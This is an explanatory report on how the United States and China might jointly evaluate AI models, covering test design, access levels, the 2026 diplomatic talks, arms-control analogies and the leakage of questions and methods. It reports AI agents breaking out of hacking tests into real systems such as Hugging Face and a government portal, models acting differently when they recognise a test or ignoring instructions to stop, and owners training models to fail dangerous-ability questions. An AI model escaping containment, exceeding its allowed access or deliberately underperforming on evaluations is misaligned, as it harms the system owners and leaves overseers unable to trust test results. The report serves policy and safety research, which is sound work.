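# Joint AI evaluation between rival states: why it is harder than other safety cooperation, and how to limit what it reveals

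## What a joint AI evaluation involves and where US–China talks stand

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and since 2023 several governments have created bodies that run their own. In a joint evaluation, two or more states share part of this work: the test design, the questions, the model or the results. Allied governments have held several. The United States and China, home to most of the strongest models, agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI risks, and in November the American side said it expected the talks to cover testing methods. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the two governments testing a model together.

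Testers who probe a model for one dangerous ability usually learn other things about it, and the model's owner learns something about the testers from the questions they ask. Allies can often accept this, but it may be enough to keep rivals from starting a joint evaluation. How much each side learns depends on who supplies which part of the test.

### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation needs a model and a set of questions or tasks. Evaluators keep some questions secret (held-out questions), because a developer can train a model on any published question, even by accident, and the score then measures memory. The test harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, lets it act and scores the result. Elicitation means getting the model's best performance by adjusting prompts, choosing tools and sometimes training the model further.

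Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a badly secured web server. They build such a server on an isolated network and hide a random string in a file that only an administrator can open. The harness sends the model the server's address, an instruction to find the string and a list of permitted tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the services running on the server. The harness executes the command and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, say 100 commands. The harness then compares the answer with the hidden string and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

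Scoring is easy here because the right answer is a known string. If the task is to explain how to grow a pathogen, someone has to grade the explanation, and whoever writes the marking scheme must know which explanations would work.

A model given the same prompt twice will often act differently, so evaluators learn little from one attempt. If three of ten attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Evaluators also have to decide whether to focus on the success rate per attempt or the chance of at least one success in several attempts. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times and needs to succeed only once has a chance of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Giving the same model better tools might then turn three successes into eight, so a reader who sees a low score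 without the method cannot tell whether it reflects a weak model or too little effort by the evaluators.

### Ability, behaviour and access

The server task tests ability, so the evaluators try to get the best performance they can from the model. They could use the same network to test behaviour by asking the model to repair a broken web page, leaving the password to another machine in a nearby file, and recording whether the model uses it to access that machine without being asked. A test of behaviour is meant to show how the model ordinarily acts, and a model that recognises a test may act differently, so the situation has to look ordinary.

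The behaviour of AI systems has moved up the diplomatic agenda during 2026. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that one concern around the November summit is the American developer OpenAI's AI agents, which had hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said the topics in September had included uncontrolled agents and cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors.

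What a test can establish also depends on how much access the owner gives the testers. Query access lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a paying customer does. Commercial models have safeguards: they are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and filters block such requests. A tester who asks one about nerve agents will mostly get refusals. Testers can use these refusals to judge the safeguards, but they learn little from them about what the model knows or what someone who bypassed the safeguards could extract. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore ask for a version that rarely refuses, with the filters off.

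The fullest access is to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, study its internal workings, train it further, and keep a copy.

The type of access also determines what each side sees. Under query access, testers send their questions to the owner's computers, where the owner can record them. If the owner hands over the weights instead, the testers receive the model and keep their questions to themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government can test one in private and without permission, as the American testing body did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American models are mostly closed, so American testers can already examine much of what China builds, and Chinese testers cannot do the same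 in return. Bessent told the news site Axios, as Brown reported, that the Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as the American ones and lacked guardrails, but he cited no measurement and is a party to the rivalry.

### Who holds the models, the questions and the secrets

The models are held by private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) in China. A government that wants more access to a closed model than a customer gets needs the company's agreement or a law that compels the company to provide it. In the Axios interview that Brown reported, Bessent said American government reviews of new models are voluntary for now, though the administration reserves the right to intervene if a laboratory goes ahead despite safety concerns.

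Government testing bodies hold many of the test questions. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025, is part of the Commerce Department. Both write their own tests and, by agreement with developers, have examined models before release. They belong to a network founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members have run joint testing exercises.

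China spreads the same work over several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the security assessments and filings that companies complete before they offer certain AI services to the public. TC260, a standards committee, writes technical guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests. Since 2025, a coalition of such institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has presented itself abroad as the counterpart of the foreign institutes.

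Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained the limits of the Chinese system in an interview with The Indian Express. Regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before launch, but the duties fall on companies that provide a service to the public, and publishing a model's weights alone may not count as one. TC260's latest safety framework covers the risk of models deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and it calls for developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and neither it nor American law gives outside evaluators a right to continuing access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, but Zhao says this is still only a proposal.

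Weapons laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services hold the most sensitive knowledge. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, can judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is correct and whether it goes beyond what is already public. Neither a company nor a testing body can write the criteria for grading such answers without the agency's help. A serious test of a weapons-related ability therefore needs the consent of a company, a testing body and a security agency even before a foreign government is involved. A joint test that drew on both countries' models and secrets would need the consent of all three in each country.

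### The US–China dialogue

Official talks on AI between the two countries began under President Joe Biden, with a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. Chinese technology ministries took part in a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but Beijing seemed to regard the talks as another way to stabilize the overall relationship, while the Americans came to manage particular risks. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

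The current dialogue dates from President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Bessent had spoken days earlier of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Relations were tense because the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale.

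Four months passed before the two sides met to discuss AI. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the session would be the first official one devoted to AI alone in Trump's second term. China's commerce ministry later said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had set up the dialogue within the existing trade consultations and held a first session during the 20–23 September round (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

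Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. On 25 September the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents and said that the next exchange would take place by November, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). It called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relays the Russian state broadcaster RT and so deserves some caution. In the same account, Trump rules out sharing American advances in AI, saying that a country in the lead does not want to share.

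Bessent and He are economic officials, and neither runs a body that tests models. This may matter more than how friendly the summits are. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps. CAISI could do part of this for the United States, but it is less clear who would do it for China.

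Testing was first mentioned publicly on 10 November, in a speech that Bessent gave in New York. He said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials can use documents or talks to exchange practices such as how many attempts to make at each task, how to isolate a test network and when in development to test. They can do this without showing each other a model, a held-out question or a result. A joint evaluation begins when the two sides design a particular test together, or when one gives the other a question, a model or a result from that test. Bessent did not announce a joint evaluation, and his statement was an expectation about future talks.

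Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Before the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Daily Sabah reported. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention testing models.

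Trump sounded more accommodating afterwards. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The positions are compatible if Trump objects only to global rules and not to bilateral ones, but he gave no details. The most definite outcome was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said on 20 November the leaders had reached (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, even this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further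 restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The two armed forces have gone further in setting up formal arrangements for cooperation. Their officers held working-group meetings in November on crisis communication and safety at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), and were negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. No report up to early December describes a comparable group for testing AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) dates to 14–15 December.

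## Deciding whether to test together: why evaluation is harder than other safety cooperation

Rival governments that want to work together on AI safety could start with something easier than joint evaluation, such as agreeing on guidelines, developing methods for checking each other's claims, or building tools that both sides use. Researchers who compared these kinds of cooperation ranked evaluation among the harder ones. Their reasons are mostly sound, but the activities they compared were not quite equivalent, and a government that followed their ranking too closely would rule out some tests that carry little risk.

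### Four risks in four kinds of cooperation

The ranking comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Its 22 authors work at universities and policy institutes in Europe and North America, and none lists a Chinese affiliation, so the paper mostly describes the risks as Western researchers see them.

They consider four risks of joint work. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival more than oneself, which mainly worries the state in the lead. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, because researchers need to know where a country's networks are weak to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to them. It could also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

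The authors assess these risks in four areas of work. The table summarises their judgements, which rest on argument and examples because nobody has measured the risks.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Openings for deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely, unless a method uncovers properties the developer did not know of | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts under check | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden flaws that let a partner fake compliance |
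| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable if the text leaves out security details | None directly, though states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, tampering |
| Evaluation | Unlikely directly, though a hard test can become a target | Real where testers share methods for getting the best performance | Depends on the subject: high for hacking, low for bias | Low for shared question sets, higher when partners get access to models |

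Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about AI systems. For example, an inspector might want to check a developer's claim that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without seeing the model or its training data. Bucknall and colleagues expect such research to do little for AI abilities, because a method for measuring computing use does not make a model better at anything. But they warn that developing checks that run on the chips themselves could require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and that a partner could build in a flaw that lets it cheat later. They suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws.

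Shared protocols are easier still. They record what both sides already know, such as what a company should do when a model crosses a danger threshold, or what counts as an AI incident. Drafting one requires no access to anyone's model. The main drawback is political, since governments and companies use standards bodies to promote their own interests. Chinese participants reportedly pushed standards through an international telecommunications body, and China then applied them to foreign firms at home, though such misuse is said to be the exception.

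Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train dangerous models, and either partner could tamper with it. According to the paper, cooperating on general software for running tests carries little danger. The international network of safety institutes used two such tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a pilot exercise.

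Joint evaluation is harder than other safety cooperation for several reasons. Testers look for ways to get the best performance from a model, and a rival could use the same methods to improve its own models. A test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may draw on state secrets. If the partners go beyond writing questions and run tests together, they may also need privileged access to each other's models and computers.

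Verification differs from evaluation largely because it confirms a claim rather than discovering something unknown. Asking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is confirmation, while asking what data the developer used is discovery. A party that agrees to a confirmation knows in advance what the other side will learn, provided the method works as designed. In an evaluation, perhaps nobody knows in advance. The model's owner can run its own tests first, but it cannot test the model on questions that the other side has kept secret, and the other side may find an ability that the owner missed.

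States could turn some evaluations into confirmations, where the visitors check only a specific claim by the model's owner, such as that the model solves fewer than one in ten of an agreed set of tasks. This limits what the visitors are entitled to learn, but they still have to see enough to believe the result, and how much they need to see is a large part of the problem.

### How far the ranking holds

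In part, the paper compares research on verification with running actual tests. Researchers can design a method for measuring computing use at a desk. Applying it may mean sending inspectors into a data centre, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that the inspectors could learn what hardware is installed, where it is vulnerable and what security systems protect it. Research on evaluation can also be done at a desk. Two countries could study how to detect that test questions have leaked into a model's training data, or how to tell whether a score is reliable, without showing each other a model. Bucknall and colleagues expect such foundational work to reveal little, and they see limited opportunities for harm in jointly building benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

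The gap between evaluation and verification narrows if we compare research with research and fieldwork with fieldwork. Research is fairly safe in both areas, and fieldwork in either can reveal secrets. Evaluation is still harder because its results are more open-ended and its most important subjects overlap with military and intelligence work. But what the states examine probably matters more than whether we call it evaluation or verification. For example, a joint test of whether models invent legal citations seems safer than a joint inspection of a data centre full of advanced chips.

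The ranking also leaves out the benefits of cooperating in each area, which the authors say they did not study. They add that their findings do not mean that rivals should avoid evaluation. Some questions can be answered only by testing. Agreeing on a common definition of an AI incident would carry almost no risk, but it would not help either government find out whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen.

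### Why seeing enough may mean seeing too much

States have faced a version of this problem in arms control for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons when an agreement would save both of them money. They think the usual answer, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can see whether a state is arming can often also see things that their government could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

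Their model has two states. B could arm in secret, and A watches for signs of it. In each period, B's attempt to arm succeeds with probability p. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which rises as B opens itself to inspection. A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches B. In simplified notation, B has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[p + τ(1 − p)]S ≥ δpG − k

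Here S is the most A can offer B for complying, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished B, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A notices.

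A state has to watch its rival more closely if the rival can arm faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the deal holds only if A would detect at least 43% of failed attempts. If the chance is 30%, A would have to detect at least 78% of them.

Openness also has an upper limit. The more A learns from its inspections, the better it would do in a war or an arms race against B, and beyond some point A would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. B expects this and refuses inspections that close. For a deal to hold in the model, what A could get by attacking while B is open, plus what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming, must not exceed the total value the two can share. A deal that needs inspections is possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no more than B can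 safely allow. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because these took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could track them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, where limits would have required inspections. British officials opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies the country had.

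One striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden those programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office ran his bodyguards, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although by then he had none.

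The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets an inspection could expose. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the problem at a missile factory by using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

### Applying the trade-off to a model

Suppose two governments agree not to allow the release of any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that each may test the other's models to check. The testers would need a great deal of access to be confident of catching a dangerous model. They would want a version that rarely refuses, many attempts, and freedom to choose their own methods.

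Each of these also makes it easier to learn things that the agreement does not cover. Inspectors at a missile factory can stay at one gate, but testers who can ask a model about pathogens can also ask it about radar or software flaws, unless the owner restricts their questions. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. With a general-purpose model, switching from one to the other may take only a different prompt. The testers' questions also show what they are worried about, so each government in a joint test may be inspecting the other and being inspected at the same time.

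Better testing methods do not necessarily solve this. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues, technology that makes an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage more effective, which may make the monitored state less willing to agree. A method that finds dangerous abilities more reliably would help two governments only if it did not also reveal much more about a model's other abilities. A narrow improvement, such as a better way of telling whether a particular answer about pathogens is correct, would be more useful than a better general-purpose test.

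The trade-off may be less severe for AI than this suggests, for two reasons. The first is that many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can already study them without China's cooperation. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States thought its own openness put it at a disadvantage during the Cold War, and it pressed for inspections. With AI models the positions are nearly reversed, so China has more reason to ask for access and the United States has less to gain by granting it.

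The second reason is that Coe and Vaynman model agreements that somebody might break, while a joint test does not have to enforce anything. If two governments only want to learn, for example, how often models give dangerous medical advice, neither has to catch the other cheating. They can choose whatever level of access both find safe and accept that the result will be uncertain. The lower limit on openness applies again once a government wants to rely on the result, for example to decide whether it can safely hold back a new model in exchange for the other side doing the same. This is a good reason to keep a first joint test separate from any promise about what either side will build or release.

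The comparison with arms control has other limits. A writer in War on the Rocks considers the trade-off useful for thinking about AI but warns against borrowing arms-control strategy as well. Some arms-control agreements relied partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A state that expects the AI race to give it a lasting monopoly may see no such reason for restraint. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and is now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was asked in October whether arms control was the right framework at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

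The lesson from Iraq seems to apply to AI testing too. A government that refuses to let foreign testers examine a model may be hiding a dangerous ability, but it may equally be protecting a trade secret, a military use or an embarrassing weakness. Whoever proposes a joint test should decide beforehand how to interpret a refusal, or the proposal could increase suspicion.

### Is a test more like a simple lock or a complicated one?

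Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology outright. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's study of such transfers, *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), give two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental explosion, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

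More complicated locks are harder to share for the same reason. If a lock is built deep into a weapon, an engineer cannot explain how to fit it without discussing the weapon's design. The partner may also need long conversations and practical help to get it working, and each conversation is another chance to reveal sensitive information.

Governments can share some knowledge about evaluation without seeing each other's models. One government can tell another that testers should repeat each task, keep some questions secret and cut the test network off from the internet, and the recipient can apply this advice alone. A test of whether a model can help design a nerve agent is harder to share. Its value lies in the questions and the marking guide, and both contain the chemistry that the test is meant to keep out of the wrong hands, so American experts could not hand over the guide without giving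 away some of that knowledge.

A joint test also differs from both kinds of lock because its purpose is for the two sides to learn something together. The Soviet Union could benefit from the lock designs without the United States learning anything about Soviet weapons. Governments that mainly want the other side's AI to be safer may therefore do better to give away a method than to propose a shared test.

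### Tests that escape

The fourth risk in the paper by Bucknall and colleagues concerns partners who intend harm, but a test can also cause harm without anyone intending it, as happened in July 2026. Some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability.

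OpenAI was not alone. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had allowed its own models to get into real systems.

Both companies could at least explain what had happened and deal with the victims in the ordinary way. Between rival states, the same accident could be much more dangerous. If testers from both countries set an American model to attack a simulated power company, and the model escaped and entered a real one in China, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack that used the test as cover. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

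The channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced in September should help with this, once they settle what counts as an incident and who answers on each side. But it will help only if both sides respond when contacted. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

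A joint test is not obviously worse in this respect than a national one. If an agent escapes from a purely American test and reaches China, Chinese officials have only the American account of what happened. In a joint test, people from both countries know when the test began and what it was supposed to do, and both can keep a record of the agent's commands. That makes an innocent explanation easier to believe. But both governments would share the blame, and a dispute over whose configuration failed could damage the talks the test was meant to support. The danger also depends on the type of test. A model that only answers written questions, with no tools or connection to other systems, cannot break into a power company.

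The incidents are a stronger reason to exchange containment methods than to test agents together. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings discussion reported by China Daily, suggested technical exchanges on how to build sandboxes that actually constrain the models. Sandboxes are the closed environments in which testers run agents. He also mentioned tests for loss of control and for models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. General advice about containment would be useful to both countries even if they never tested a model together, which makes it much like the early nuclear locks. A detailed account of how an agent got out would be more sensitive, because it could also show someone how to break in.

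### What a joint test could add

The best argument for testing together is that neither government has much reason to believe the other's tests. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. If either government announced that the other's newest model could help terrorists, the other would probably call that groundless too. A result that both helped produce would be harder to dismiss. It might also supply some of the data that Lewis says negotiators lack.

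Both countries say they share these dangers. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. China Daily is a state newspaper, but Bessent's list of topics for the talks is very similar.

A sceptic can answer that governments can agree on many facts without giving each other access to their best models. Two national laboratories could download the same open-weight model, give it the same public questions and compare scores. If the scores matched, they would have jointly established a fact about the model without revealing a private model or a secret question. This would still be a joint evaluation, but a very light one. It would not cover the strongest closed models, which may be the ones that worry the other side most.

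Joint tests might also reduce false alarms. Zhou Bo, also at Tsinghua, told China Daily that uncertainty about the harm AI could do can heighten fears. Bessent similarly said in his November speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. A government that does not know what its rival's models can do may assume the worst and neglect safety to keep up. Some older agreements between rivals were also meant to reduce uncertainty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution, to make their armed forces more predictable to one another.

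But more information can also alarm people. If a test shows that a rival's model is better at hacking than anyone expected, it gives them evidence for their fears. Revealing weakness can cause trouble too. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain objected to arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because France would see how unprepared Britain was and stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany. A country that has persuaded its allies or investors that its AI is nearly the best in the world might avoid a shared test of ability for similar reasons. Tests of behaviour seem less likely to upset the balance of power. Learning that a rival's model sometimes ignores instructions to stop is worrying, but it does not make the rival look much stronger, and both sides have reason to want the problem fixed.

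Some people value joint work mainly for the contact it creates. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time. He also stresses that official talks give Chinese participants permission from the top to engage. Sun says the alert system requires the two countries only to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things, not to trust each other first. Engineers who had run even a trivial test together would know whom to call when something went wrong and have some idea of how the other side works.

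Lim and Kok also report doubts about this. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects the substance to come only after trust has developed. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore accepts that an alert system could build confidence but questions whether the two countries would use it effectively, and he notes that the arrangement leaves out private companies. Their absence is an even greater obstacle to joint testing, because they own the models. Officials can also get to know each other by exchanging testing practices, which Bessent said he expected and which is less risky than a joint test.

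Joint testing could also show how models behave in different languages, a more practical benefit that the diplomatic arguments tend to overlook. Models may behave differently from one language to another, and judging their answers takes people who know the language and culture well. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation could be especially useful here. Chinese testers are better placed to notice if an American model gives worse safety advice in Chinese, and American testers could do the same for Chinese models in English. Both countries would benefit because their companies sell to people who speak many languages, and the tests need not involve military secrets.

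Whether to test together therefore depends on how much a joint test would add to two separate ones. For an open-weight model and a public set of questions, it adds a check on each side's work and carries very little risk. For a closed model and a dangerous ability, it could add much more, since the other side may have no way to find out alone whether the model has that ability, but the owner and the testers also have the most to lose. Two governments with no experience of working together would take a large risk by starting there. If they started with a test whose result neither minds the other knowing, they could still learn a good deal about each other's habits and about whether their laboratories can reproduce each other's results.

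## What the testing side gives away: questions, methods and knowledge of threats

The side that brings a test reveals its questions and often its methods for getting the best performance from a model. It may also give the rival a way to measure progress towards a dangerous ability. From the choice of questions, the rival can infer something about which threats the testing side understands and fears. A government can replace leaked questions within months, but the rival keeps whatever it learned from a question about weapons.

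### Questions that work only once

Under query access, a model's owner can record the questions and train its next model on them, unless the two sides find a way to hide the questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model would answer 40% of them correctly without such training. If the owner recorded 30 of the questions in an earlier round and trained the model to get them all right, its expected score is 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58. In a test of a dangerous ability, the owner may instead want a low score and train the model to fail those 30 questions, which lowers the expected score to 28. Testers who don't know that the questions leaked can't tell either result from a real change in ability.

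Small changes to a question may not help. In the server task described earlier, the testers can hide a new random string each time, but a model that has learned the route into the server will still find it. The testers can also write fresh questions of similar difficulty and check whether the model does much better or worse on the old ones, but this reveals the fresh questions to the owner as well.

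The questions can also leak to people outside the test. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that leaks become more likely as more parties hold the same information. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Even a single institute has to keep working on security. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI described recent security changes to its tests of dangerous abilities and the work that remained.

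The harm lasts until the testers have replaced the test. They can rewrite a few hundred questions about everyday medical advice fairly easily, but replacing a simulated company network takes a lot of work. One of UK AISI's simulated networks takes a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through, and it presumably took much longer to build.

### Methods that raise the score

Elicitation methods are more sensitive than most test questions because they often also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which markedly improved models' performance on many tasks. Evaluators still find this prompt valuable, and developers have put it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

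In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement without such a technique. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

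One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's training had used 20 times as much computing power as Toolformer's, so they put the gain at more than 20. The extra training used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain of more than 9 on many tests and needed no extra training, though each answer took about ten times as much computing power.

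Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5. They took their data from other papers and ran no experiments, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products, so a rival would learn little from seeing those today.

More recent gains have come from letting models work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) describes tests in which the British institute raised its limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they reached the same rate on 14-hour tasks. On software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens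 improved performance by about 25%. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and discarded its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a similar comparison on unpublished games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard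 harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's memory features.

A rival watching tests like these would probably not learn much from the token limits, since letting a model run for longer is public advice that anyone with enough computing power can follow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. A model's owner usually knows best how to run it. The memory settings, for example, were features that OpenAI had already built for its own products, so outside testers had nothing to teach it about them.

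Testers can give away a valuable method by using it on a model whose owner does not know it. If American government testers used a technique learned from an American company on a Chinese model under query access, the Chinese owner could record much of it. Chinese testers would take the same risk if they used a method for getting more out of limited computing power. Testers could also lose the trust of companies at home. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop giving information to an institute that mishandles their intellectual property, especially where no law requires them to provide it.

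A government cannot take back a method it has revealed, but the advantage this gives a rival may not last long. OpenAI published its two settings in July 2026, and by September ARC Prize was reporting results with and without features of this kind. A technique that every laboratory is likely to find within a year deserves less protection than one that depends on unusual data or expertise.

### A score as a target

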